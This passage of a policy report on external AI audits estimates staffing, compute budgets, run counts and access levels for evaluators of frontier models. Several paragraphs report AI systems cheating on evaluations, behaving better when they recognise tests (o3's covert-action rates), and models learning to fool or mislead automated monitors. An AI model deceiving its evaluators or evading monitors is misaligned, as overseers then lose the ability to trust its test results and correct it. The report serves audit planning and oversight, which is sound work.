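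People planning a programme are most likely to overestimate how many weeks each employee can spend on audits. After holidays, illness and training, a full-time employee might have 44 working weeks left in a year, and some of those go to keeping the evaluator's tests up to date. METR's original measure of model ability mostly used tasks that took human contractors eight hours or less. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) states that frontier models could complete many of these tasks by late 2025 and that METR was building longer ones. Updating tests takes more work as models improve. If five people each attempt a 40-hour task to establish how long it takes a human, that task takes five person-weeks before any model has tried it. An organisation that maintains its own tests can reasonably assume 30 weeks of auditing per person per year.

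As an illustration, take an evaluator that audits five developers twice a year in three workstreams, each of which takes 12 person-weeks:

- 5 × 3 × 12 × 2 = 360 person-weeks a year
- 360 ÷ 30 = 12 people
- 12 + 50% = 18 people

The 50% margin covers writing the report, negotiating redactions, answering the developer's comments and later checking whether the developer fixed the problems. It may be too small, since METR needed nine weeks to publish its four-company pilot after the four-week window closed.

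The next table varies one or two assumptions at a time.

| Illustrative case | Person-weeks a year | Auditors | With 50% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 360 | 12 | 18 |
| One cycle a year | 180 | 6 | 9 |
| Four cycles a year | 720 | 24 | 36 |
| 24 person-weeks per workstream | 720 | 24 | 36 |
| 24 person-weeks per workstream, four cycles a year | 1,440 | 48 | 72 |
| Only 20 audit weeks per person | 360 | 18 | 27 |

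METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. The base case would take more than a third of them, and quarterly audits would take more than 70%. A rough guess is that each AAL-2 audit would take 100 person-weeks. At that rate, two cycles a year at five developers would take 1,000 person-weeks, or 50 people with the margin, which is slightly more than METR's entire staff.

These comparisons are optimistic, because many METR employees do work other than assessing companies, such as policy, operations, and research on model capabilities and monitoring. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) needed eleven contributors for a single update on what public models can do. METR has also assigned six embedded evaluators to Anthropic, whereas the base case allows an average of 3.6 people per developer.

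Still, the formula shows which commitments need the most staff. Adding a sixth developer to the base case would take about four more people, while auditing the original five every quarter would take another 18. An evaluator short of staff might therefore offer quarterly reviews only of the parts that change fastest, such as the newest internal model and the safeguards around it.

The formula does not account for staff specialization. The base case provides four auditors per workstream before the margin, and a governance specialist cannot stand in for a biologist. If one of the four biologists resigned, the evaluator would lose a quarter of its biology capacity at all five developers until it found a replacement.

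### Which skills are scarce

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, along with specialists in subjects such as biological weapons. Gomez and colleagues say that testing models requires AI safety specialists, who are scarce. But people who already audit IT and security in other industries can do much of the work on access controls, logging and incident response. Governance reviews can follow established methods and need few special tools.

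Gomez and colleagues wrote about auditors inside a company, but outside auditors need much the same skills. In the base case, the scarcest specialists might fill only one of the three workstreams, or about six of the 18 posts. Brundage and colleagues point out that the market already has plenty of penetration testers, who break into a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses. They also list law and accounting firms as possible auditors or subcontractors. A nonprofit that subcontracted this work could focus its own hiring on people who understand models.

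Subcontracting only works if somebody understands how the parts fit together. An experienced security auditor could confirm that a company logs everything its agents do but miss how an agent might mislead the system that reads the logs. Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to see the results of any separate security review, so that the reviews leave no gap between ordinary risks such as theft and AI-specific ones such as tampering with training data. Lead auditors with this breadth of knowledge are probably the hardest people to hire.

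METR has found staff in several places. In autumn 2025 it hired Tom Cunningham, a senior economist and most recently a data scientist at OpenAI. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), it then hired researchers from top PhD programmes and moved some of its best infrastructure contractors into full-time jobs. It also hired operations and policy staff, including an experienced chief operating officer.

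METR attributed this hiring to strong interest from candidates and to generous donors, so a lack of applicants doesn't seem to have been its main difficulty in the first half of 2026. But some of these hires add less capacity than a new, experienced auditor would. The contractors were already working for METR, and a new graduate is unlikely to be ready to lead an audit of a large company. New staff also take up experienced colleagues' time. If each of six recruits needs a fifth of an experienced colleague's week, the evaluator temporarily loses the equivalent of more than one full-time experienced auditor.

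Developers compete with auditors for researchers, and they can offer AI resources as well as pay. Many OpenAI employees use AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day, according to Mother Jones. A nonprofit that relies on free tokens would struggle to match that. But it can offer independence and the chance to see inside several companies, which probably appeals to people who are worried about where the technology is going.

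Developers could also do more of the checking themselves. Gomez and colleagues consider a "co-sourced" internal audit, in which a chief audit executive employed by the company leads the work and brings in outside specialists. This team could check access controls and logs every month, and an external auditor could then repeat a sample of its checks. This would shorten the external audit, but outsiders would have to trust more of the company's own work. The internal team would also recruit from the same small pool of people as external auditors, using the developer's budget.

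### Conflicts of interest and walled-off staff

Many of the people best qualified to audit a developer have worked for one, and others may want to work for one. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts own shares in frontier developers and that excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. They would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit and require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs.

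Former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that Anthropic recently listed on the stock market. This should make it easier for former Anthropic employees to sell, although companies often restrict sales for a period after listing. METR disclosed that none of its employees held Anthropic shares at the time of its autumn study.

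Conflicts of interest over future jobs are harder to guard against. Mother Jones reports that after one of the four researchers on the Anthropic study received and declined a job offer from the company, METR changed its policy to require anyone in that position to withdraw. The new rule protects an audit's credibility, but under it the study would have lost a quarter of its researchers partway through, and any replacement would have had to learn the data from scratch. It also lets a developer disrupt an audit, intentionally or not, by offering an auditor a job.

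A cooling-off period is a set time that must pass before someone who leaves a developer may audit it, or before an auditor may join a company they have audited. Brundage and colleagues want both kinds. They accept that a long period could be impractical in such a small field, and suggest that recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question instead of leading an audit. The restriction on auditors joining developers may hurt recruitment more, because a young researcher who joined an evaluator would give up, for a time, the chance to work at some of the leading companies in the field.

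Personal ties present a similar problem. Mother Jones reports that METR disclosed in May that some employees were socially close to people at AI developers. The magazine also notes that Ajeya Cotra of METR is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. In a field of a few dozen organisations, a rule excluding everyone with a friend or relative at a developer would leave hardly anyone to do the work. It seems more practical to disclose such ties and keep people with the closest ones from auditing the company concerned.

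Confidentiality can reduce capacity further. An auditor who has seen one developer's research plans could accidentally reveal something to a competitor, perhaps by asking an unusually well-informed question. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing "clean teams" from company mergers. Members can see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict. An evaluator could go further and limit each auditor to one developer.

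In the base case, each workstream at each developer takes 24 person-weeks a year, which is 1.2 people including the margin. With five developers and three workstreams, that adds up to 18 people if they can move freely between companies. If every workstream at every developer needs its own full-time specialists, 1.2 rounds up to two and the total becomes 30, so the evaluator would be paying 12 more people to complete the same audits. Rounding down to one specialist each would take only 15 people, but they would fall behind, and nobody could cover for a colleague who was ill.

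Strict separation also makes auditors worse at comparing companies. Someone who has examined the monitoring at three companies can tell when a fourth company's is unusually weak. Separating only the auditors who see the most valuable secrets would be cheaper. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of the audit team see certain material on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The other auditors could keep moving between developers.

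### How far AI can stretch a small team

Evaluators already use AI for some of the reading. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, it had an AI review the model's written reasoning. The review detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR still had to question OpenAI and decide whether to believe the answers. It asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

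Using an AI reviewer to select which records people read can save a great deal of labour. Suppose an evaluation produces 10,000 records of agents at work, and each takes a person an hour to read. Reading them all would take 250 person-weeks. Now suppose the agents cheated in 50 of them, and an AI reviewer finds 45 of these and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. People would have about 145 flagged records to read, which would take less than four person-weeks.

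The five cases that the AI missed are hard to find because they are among nearly 9,900 records that it passed as clean. A person who read 100 of those records at random would have only about a 5% chance of finding one. It is more efficient to test the AI on records where people already know what happened. METR has published MALT, a dataset of examples of behaviour that threatens the integrity of evaluations, for this kind of purpose. The UK's AISI has used it to test how reliably different monitors detect such behaviour.

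METR's research also suggests when an AI reviewer is likely to work. In one experiment, a model worked on an advanced problem in one science, such as biology, while trying to make an automated monitor believe that the problem came from another, such as chemistry. Monitors that could read the model's reasoning were highly effective when the model needed to reason to solve the problem, largely because it nearly always wrote down its plan to evade the monitor. An evaluator without access to the reasoning would lose most of this advantage and need more people to examine the model's actions.

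The method can also fail completely. METR found that a small model trained directly against a monitor based on the much larger GPT-4o could learn to fool the monitor. A developer that trained its models against a monitor like the auditor's could make the auditor's tool unreliable, even without meaning to. Auditors need to ask how the company trained the model, because they cannot learn this from the transcripts alone.

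Stronger models are better monitors but also better at evading monitors, so an evaluator has to revalidate its reviewer as the models change. METR hopes to work out how much weaker, and therefore cheaper, a monitor can safely be than the model it watches.

Designing tests has been much harder to automate. For the capability update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Yet METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both results could be true if METR's bar is lower than the standard its researchers set for designs they would use. The models had clearly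 improved, so someone planning a programme for 2027 should not assume that models will still be useless for this work by the end of the programme.

In the same update, models fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. This is relevant to auditing because deciding whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion is more like judging an argument than fixing code. Progress on such work is also hard to measure because people have to assess each answer. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish, so evaluators may not know exactly when they can hand some of this work to models.

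Automation also does little about a model's awareness of being tested, which the International AI Safety Report warned of in February. Software can easily multiply the number of tests, but if the model recognises all of them and behaves well, ten thousand reassuring results are little more informative than ten. Scenarios written by AI could make this worse if they share features that reveal they are tests. People can look for signs of recognition in the model's reasoning, rewrite scenarios that seem artificial, and compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary work inside the company. That comparison depends on access to the company's records, which a faster testing tool cannot replace.

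For the base case, suppose that reading transcripts takes four of the 12 person-weeks in each workstream and AI saves three of those four. The yearly total falls from 360 person-weeks to 270, so nine auditors can do the work instead of 12. The six people in the margin are still needed to negotiate redactions, write the conclusions and defend them to the company, so the evaluator would need 15 people instead of 18. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to make audits cheaper over time, but add that auditors may need to spend more on computing power as the stakes rise, which could cancel out the saving.

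## Budgeting the compute

An audit's compute bill depends mainly on how long each test runs and how often the evaluator repeats it. METR's costs are hard to compare with those of other evaluators because it runs a model until its performance stops improving, whatever the expense. The philosopher Toby Ord learned this when he asked METR what its benchmarking cost. But other researchers have published enough prices and token counts since 2025 to support an estimate.

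### What uses the compute

An agent works in steps, such as reading a file or running a command. After each step, the software around the model sends it the whole history again so the model can choose the next step. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on construction-finance tasks, about 97% of the tokens were input, mostly because of this resending. Because the history grows, doubling the number of steps can more than double the cost of a run, until the software starts replacing old steps with a summary.

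The software around the model, often called a scaffold, also controls which tools the agent has and when it may try again. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that costs on identical tasks differed by a factor of 33 in a $22,000 comparison of agent configurations. A slow scaffold can also make a model look less capable than it is. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that most of the gap between two scaffolds disappeared when agents had up to 32 times the original time limit. An evaluator who gets a low score should try a second scaffold or a longer limit before trusting the result, and either check adds to the cost of the evaluation.

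Grading can be expensive too. In PaperBench, an OpenAI test in which agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, the agent's model use costs about $8,000 and an automated grader adds $1,320. Hugging Face estimates that a stronger grader would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 for the set, which is about twice the cost of the agent's model use.

All of this is for model use, and the evaluator's own hardware is a separate cost. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a mathematics test that gives each attempt two containers (isolated software environments), one where the model works and one that checks its proof, so that the model can't tamper with the result. These containers can run on ordinary processors, but tests in which the agent itself trains models need specialised chips. One pass through RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills, takes between 56 and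 336 hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, which would cost $140 to $840 at the rental price Hugging Face assumes.

People cost far more than that, and free tokens would not cover their time or the cost of building tasks. RE-Bench compares agents with human experts, who made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each. That is up to 14 person-weeks, or about $140,000 at the $10,000 per person-week assumed earlier, although METR can reuse the results for every new model. Building tasks can be even more expensive. The chief executive of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios in July 2026 that a customer had asked for a harder cybersecurity test based on serious unpublished software vulnerabilities. A single vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

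### The cost formula

For model use, the basic formula is:

**cost = tasks × runs per task × tokens per run × price per token**

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 50 tasks, runs each one 10 times and uses 5 million tokens per run. That comes to 2.5 billion tokens, or $25,000 at $10 per million. Grading is extra, and repeating the runs with a second scaffold would double the cost.

The average price per token depends heavily on how many tokens are output and how many are cached. *TraceBench* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Cached input, which the provider has stored from an earlier step, costs $0.50 per million. The average of $10 per million tokens would fit a run in which a quarter of the tokens were output and none were cached. If 97% of the tokens were input, as in *CFAgentBench*, the average would be $5.60 and the evaluation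 would cost $14,000. If nine-tenths of that input were also cached, the average would fall to about $1.67 and the total to about $4,200.

Time is less flexible than money. At a rate limit of 200,000 tokens a minute, 2.5 billion tokens take 8.7 days of continuous running. An evaluator with six calendar days, as SecureBio had for OpenAI's Astra, could not finish on any budget. It would have to drop about a third of the runs or persuade the developer to raise the limit. It should also ask whether the limit counts cached tokens, which could be most of the total.

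A real evaluation of about this size cost less than the flat price would suggest. *DecisionBench* (2026) ran 11 models on three benchmarks under five conditions. It used 4.07 billion tokens plus 1.09 billion cached ones and cost $8,824, or about $1.71 per million tokens. The models spent 1,427 hours generating text, which would have taken 59 days one request at a time but took 11 days with many requests running in parallel. The work could also be spread over 11 models already on sale, whereas an evaluator testing one unreleased model has to send every request through whatever connection the developer provides.

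The example evaluation's $25,000 compute bill is small compared with the cost of labour. In the base case for staffing, each audit of one developer takes 36 person-weeks, or $360,000 at the same assumed rate, enough to pay for the compute for 14 runs of the evaluation. At this scale, paying for tokens isn't the main obstacle, although the number of tokens per run is rising quickly.

### How many runs are enough

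If an agent's true success rate is p and the evaluator makes n independent runs, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1−p)/n). The measured rate usually falls within two standard errors of the true one. With 100 runs and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the measured rate will probably be between 40% and 60%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

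Safety evaluators often look for rare behavior, such as an agent disabling its monitor. If the agent does this in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 300 runs. The table uses the token count, price and rate limit from the example above.

| Total runs | Standard error at a 50% success rate | Chance of seeing a 1% behaviour | Cost | Time at the rate limit |
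|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 10% | $500 | 4 hours |
| 30 | 9.1 points | 26% | $1,500 | 13 hours |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 63% | $5,000 | 1.7 days |
| 300 | 2.9 points | 95% | $15,000 | 5.2 days |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | Over 99.9% | $50,000 | 17.4 days |

If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, an evaluator who cuts 300 runs to 100 saves $10,000 and three and a half days but has more than a one-in-three chance of missing it entirely. Missing it matters because a company might run its agents a million times a month, and the behaviour would then occur 10,000 times. For a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs, the evaluator would need about 3,000 runs to have the same chance of detecting it as 300 runs give at 1%.

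These numbers are optimistic when the runs repeat a small set of tasks. Suppose an agent always solves 25 of the 50 tasks and never solves the others. Ten runs of each task give 500 results, and the formula would put the standard error at 2.2 points. But the repeats add no information, so the evaluator has only 50 useful results for predicting the agent's success on other tasks of the same kind, and the standard error is about 7 points. Adding tasks would help more than adding runs, but building them takes work.

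Repeat runs are still necessary when an agent is erratic. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which success fell from 60% in a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs. The figure an auditor needs depends on the claim being tested. A safeguard has to work every time, but a criminal using a model to break into a network may need to succeed only once in eight attempts.

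### How long to let each run go

Cutting the tokens per run saves money, as cutting the number of runs does, but it also biases the result downwards. The UK's AISI and the security company Irregular tested this on private cybersecurity tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so steady gains require exponentially more compute.

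With the 50-million-token limit, the runs cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60. At that average, five runs of each of the 71 tasks in AISI's wider suite would cost about $3,550 per model, much less than one unpublished vulnerability for EquiStamp's harder test.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the hardest tasks first. AISI estimated that the best models could complete cyber tasks about 2 hours long with 80% reliability when limited to 2.5 million tokens, and tasks about 14 hours long when limited to 50 million. A regulator who saw only the first figure would badly underestimate the models.

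A higher token limit helps more on some tasks than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with limits well above the usual ones. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, rose by 11.7 points on average when the limit went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark that evaluators already run with up to 16 million tokens, nearly doubling the limit added 0.3 points. Scores on a medical benchmark hardly rose at all with more than 600 times the usual limit. McFadyen and colleagues suspect that extra tokens help most when the agent can use them to search, check its work and revise. Hacking and mathematics allow this, so an evaluator with little money could reasonably keep its longest runs for tasks like these.

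Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found both effects in a benchmark of 68 mathematics problems that nobody had solved by August 2026. According to its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems in a run that cost roughly $20,000. Astra solved three more when Epoch AI made further attempts with larger budgets and different agent setups. It solved one of these in two of four attempts and each of the other two in one of three attempts.

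Each of those extra solutions cost more than $300, from $363 to $1,384, so repeating the original test might never have found them. The full set of attempts cost over $220,000, about 11 times as much as the benchmark run. Even then, the failures don't rule out much, because three in a row are statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%.

Some coding tests are larger still. In *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026), a benchmark that METR funded and developed with Epoch AI, agents rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that many coding benchmarks allow $1 to $10 per task, while one run of a large MirrorCode task cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. METR reportedly had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5, so it could not have completed such a run. Extra money wouldn't have helped, because each step in a run can start only after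 the previous one finishes.

### What published evaluations have cost

Most of the detailed cost figures come from academic comparisons of released models. The largest, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), cost about $40,000 for nine models on nine benchmarks. Its researchers skipped one model-benchmark pair because they expected it to cost about $20,000. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) later counted about $46,000 across 242 agent evaluations from the same project, which had grown by then.

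| Evaluation | What the money paid for | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAgentBench | 40 tasks, five runs each, at Claude Opus 4.8 prices | About $57 | *CFAgentBench* |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | One agent | $163 (median), $1,600 (maximum) | Ndzomga |
| AISI cyber tasks | One run of one task, up to 50 million tokens | About $10 (average), under $60 (maximum) | AISI |
| MirrorCode | One run of one large task | $2,600 | Epoch AI |
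| DecisionBench | 11 models, three benchmarks, five conditions | $8,824 | *DecisionBench* |
| PaperBench | One agent, 20 papers, with grading | About $9,500 | Hugging Face |
| FrontierMath Erdős | One model, one attempt at each of 68 problems | About $20,000 | Epoch AI |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models, nine benchmarks, one run each | About $40,000 | Hugging Face |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts | One model, larger budgets and repeats | Over $220,000 | Epoch AI |

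Many of these prices cover only a single run of each task. Hugging Face estimates that eight runs each would raise the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to about $320,000. Researchers also economise in ways that the price doesn't show. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave each agent 100 million tokens per task and five runs, but its budget covered only 14 problems.

Spending more doesn't guarantee a better measurement. On a test of web browsing, one agent scored 40% for $1,577, while another with a different model and scaffold scored 42% for $171. An auditor that tried only the first combination would have learned little about whether an attacker could get similar results for less.

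### Falling prices and longer tasks

Token prices are falling, but evaluators of frontier models are affected more by the rising price of running the newest models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. Over the same period, the price of running the newest models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning.

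AISI's figures show roughly how fast evaluation costs could grow. With the lower token limit, the length of cyber task that frontier models could complete doubled every 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold in a year. If evaluators lengthen their tasks to keep up, each run would need 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens each year, based on AISI's relationship between task length and tokens. At the same token price, the $25,000 evaluation would cost between $86,000 and $147,000 a year later. Lower token prices could offset much of this increase. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 but $5 for Opus 4.6.

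Rate limits would have to rise as well. If each run in the example used a billion tokens, as week-long tasks can, the evaluation would need 500 billion tokens. At 200,000 tokens a minute, that would take more than four and a half years.

Falling prices are also a reason to run expensive tests early. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) argues that thorough evaluation costs millions of dollars a year, but that the capabilities it finds soon become cheap enough for many people to use. If prices keep falling at the rate Gundlach and colleagues measured, an attack that a model can complete for $1,000 today would cost $100 to $200 in a year. They measured that rate on knowledge, mathematics and software tests, so it may not hold for hacking. Still, expensive tests give some warning of what people with small budgets may be able to do later, while cheap tests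 mainly measure what they can do now.

### Who supplies the compute

An evaluator can get compute from four main sources.

| Source | What it can cover | What the evaluator depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer credits | Use of that developer's models, including unreleased ones | The developer's goodwill and rate limits |
| Own budget | Released models, graders, rented hardware | Its income, and developers' prices and terms of use |
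| Public research cluster | Open-weight models, some graders, test environments | The cluster's allocation rules and waiting times |
| Philanthropic grant | Anything the evaluator can buy | The donor's priorities and the length of the grant |

Credits are the most useful source for testing a model before release, because evaluators cannot yet buy access to it, but they are also the easiest to withdraw. METR has also tested some open-weight Chinese models, from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, without any company involvement, since anyone can download and run them. A public cluster would suit that kind of work, but it can't run a model whose weights the developer hasn't released.

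The evaluator could use credits only for the model under test and pay for the grader itself. The developer could still end the test but would have no role in the scoring, and the evaluator could recheck old results after the credits ran out. In the PaperBench example, the grader was about 14% of the total cost, so a nonprofit could probably afford it.

A developer's money for building a test can create a subtler dependence. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems in its hardest tier, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, and five of them were among the withheld 20, so its score doesn't seem to have come from having seen the problems. Epoch AI could check this only because it had withheld some. An auditor that accepts a developer's money to build a dangerous-capability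 test should also withhold some of the problems from that developer.

### Rationing the runs

An evaluator without enough compute to run every task might start by screening models on a subset. Ndzomga found that keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. The shorter test still ranked agents in nearly the same order, but it was much worse at predicting their scores when the scaffold was new. This is a serious drawback for audits, which usually test whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold. The filter also removes the tasks that almost no earlier agent could do, where a new danger would be most likely to appear. An evaluator could use the shorter test to check whether a new model is much like its predecessor, but should add a few of the hardest tasks before relying on the result.

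Most of the remaining money should go to further runs of evaluations whose results are close to a threshold. Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards if a model succeeds at least half the time. If the model succeeds in 15% of the first 30 or so runs, it is more than five standard errors below the threshold, and the evaluator can move on after spending about $1,500. If it succeeds in 46%, the evaluator would need about 620 runs, or $31,000, for the four-point gap to equal two standard errors.

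That calculation takes the token limit as fixed, but a low score may mean that the agent ran out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues check this by comparing the score at the full limit with the score at half of it. If an agent solves 40% of tasks with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million, its score is still rising by about 10 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. The evaluator should then raise the limit on some tasks before concluding that the model is safely below the threshold. McFadyen and colleagues treat a rise of less than 1 point per tenfold increase as a sign that the score has nearly levelled off. AISI is trying to use checks like this to set "minimum informative budgets" for its own tests.

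Evaluators can also get several results from one run. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, used completed runs to calculate what the scores would have been with lower spending limits. Similarly, a 50-million-token run can show what the agent had achieved after 5, 10 or 20 million tokens. This works less well if the agent can see its remaining budget, as it can in FrontierMath Erdős, because it might have worked differently with a smaller budget. Hugging Face wants evaluators to share complete records in a common format so that others don't have to pay for the same runs. Auditors of unreleased models often couldn't share their records, but they could keep them and apply a better grader later.

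Stopping hopeless runs early saves tokens. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, a second model ended a run once the agent had submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. When the agent got no feedback, more than 90% of all runs on four of the five benchmarks ended this way, so longer limits would rarely have mattered. *EarlyEval* (2026) goes further by predicting from the early part of a run whether the agent will succeed. This method greatly reduced token use on three benchmarks while largely preserving each agent's score. But the predictor learns from other agents, and newer models are better at using long runs, so one trained on older agents could cut off the kind of late success that AISI found between 10 and 50 million tokens. To check for this, an auditor could let a random tenth of the runs marked for stopping continue and count how many succeed.

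The evaluator needs to set its stopping rules before the first run. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50% and the evaluator stops as soon as the measured rate is above half. Half the time it will stop after one run and report 100%. Stopping as soon as the rate looks reassuringly low understates the true rate, and is more tempting when the release date is close and the tokens are running out. A sound rule for a rare behaviour might be to stop at the first confirmed case or after 300 runs, whichever comes first. An evaluator that also wants to know how often the behaviour occurs has to complete all 300.

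## Securing access and enough testing time

An evaluator can hire people and raise money for tokens, but only the developer can give it access to an unreleased model. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which spells out the AI Act's requirements for the most capable models, commits the developers that sign it to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define "appropriate". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three access levels to fill this gap.

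### Three levels of access

These Access Levels (AL1 to AL3) describe what an evaluator can see and do. They are separate from Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which describe how confident people can be in an audit's conclusion.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Business days | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Prompts, answers and written reasoning; versions without safety training or filters | System prompt, training topics, filter performance | At least 20 | "Best practice" |
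| AL2, grey-box | Also fine-tuning, token probabilities and the filters' responses | Also the developer's test methods and tool settings | At least 20 | "State of the art" |
| AL3, white-box | Also the model's internal calculations and direct tests of its filters | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 | "More innovative" |

The last column is Charnock and colleagues' own reading of the Code, and they warn that meeting either of the first two standards may not be enough to comply. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation.

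At AL1, an evaluator can find out whether a model will help with a dangerous task and whether its safeguards prevent this. Comparing the normal model with a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, shows whether the model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it refused. Most existing evaluators have the staff for this. They also need to store the transcripts securely and strictly control their accounts, since a helpful-only model would be useful to a criminal. The main weakness of AL1 is that any set of prompts can cover only a tiny part of what users might type. AL1 is also unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

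AL2 helps an evaluator estimate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. The evaluator can fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. Access to token probabilities can also greatly reduce the sampling needed. If a model has a 1% chance of answering "yes" to a question it should always answer "no", an evaluator who sees only the answers needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one "yes". An evaluator who sees the probabilities can read off the 1% from a single response. Probabilities reduce sampling much less for a long agent run, whose outcome depends on thousands of tokens.

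AL2 requires engineers who can prepare training data and run the fine-tuning. The developer has to isolate the modified copies, and the evaluator has to protect any methods it finds for bypassing the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues still consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers today.

With AL3, evaluators can study whether a model internally represents something it doesn't write down, such as the fact that it is being tested. They need interpretability researchers, who work out what a model's internal calculations mean. The developer also has to give access to the model's internals without letting anyone copy its weights. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets evaluators run their own analyses on the model under that restriction. Tlaie and Farrell thought on-site evaluation would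 be better but was not yet feasible. METR and Redwood worked on-site at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, but they examined its monitoring system, not a model's internals.

Researchers don't use the labels consistently. A May 2026 report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, uses the same three levels but places raw written reasoning and system prompts at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues include both in AL1. A contract for "AL1 access" could therefore leave out the model's reasoning, so it is safer for the contract to list each item.

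### Apollo's case for access to model internals

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that black-box tests are losing value because models recognise them as tests. It makes this argument in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing.

In an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model, researchers removed passages in which the model reasoned about being evaluated, and its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. So believing it was being tested made this model behave better. The researchers had to edit the model's reasoning as it worked, which an ordinary API doesn't allow.

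Reading the reasoning may not be enough either. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model wrote that it might be in a test 0.8% of the time. Tools that examined its internal calculations found signs of unspoken awareness of being tested 6.5% of the time. Such tools can misread a model, so these cases are unconfirmed. But if the 6.5% figure is even roughly right, an outsider who could read only the reasoning would have missed most of the cases.

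Apollo Research wants evaluators to have access to at least fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning and activations (the numbers it computes internally as it produces an answer). This falls between AL2 and AL3. Apollo also proposes a parity rule, under which outside evaluators get equivalent access to any method the AI company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it.

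Apollo performs these evaluations, so it has an interest in parity. Parity is still a practical rule because it covers new methods without anyone having to rewrite a standard. It would help large evaluators most. A team of three with no interpretability researcher couldn't do much with activations and would gain more from extra testing time.

### How much time evaluators get

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, collected the terms that developers had given outside evaluators. The table shows the best terms three of them reported.

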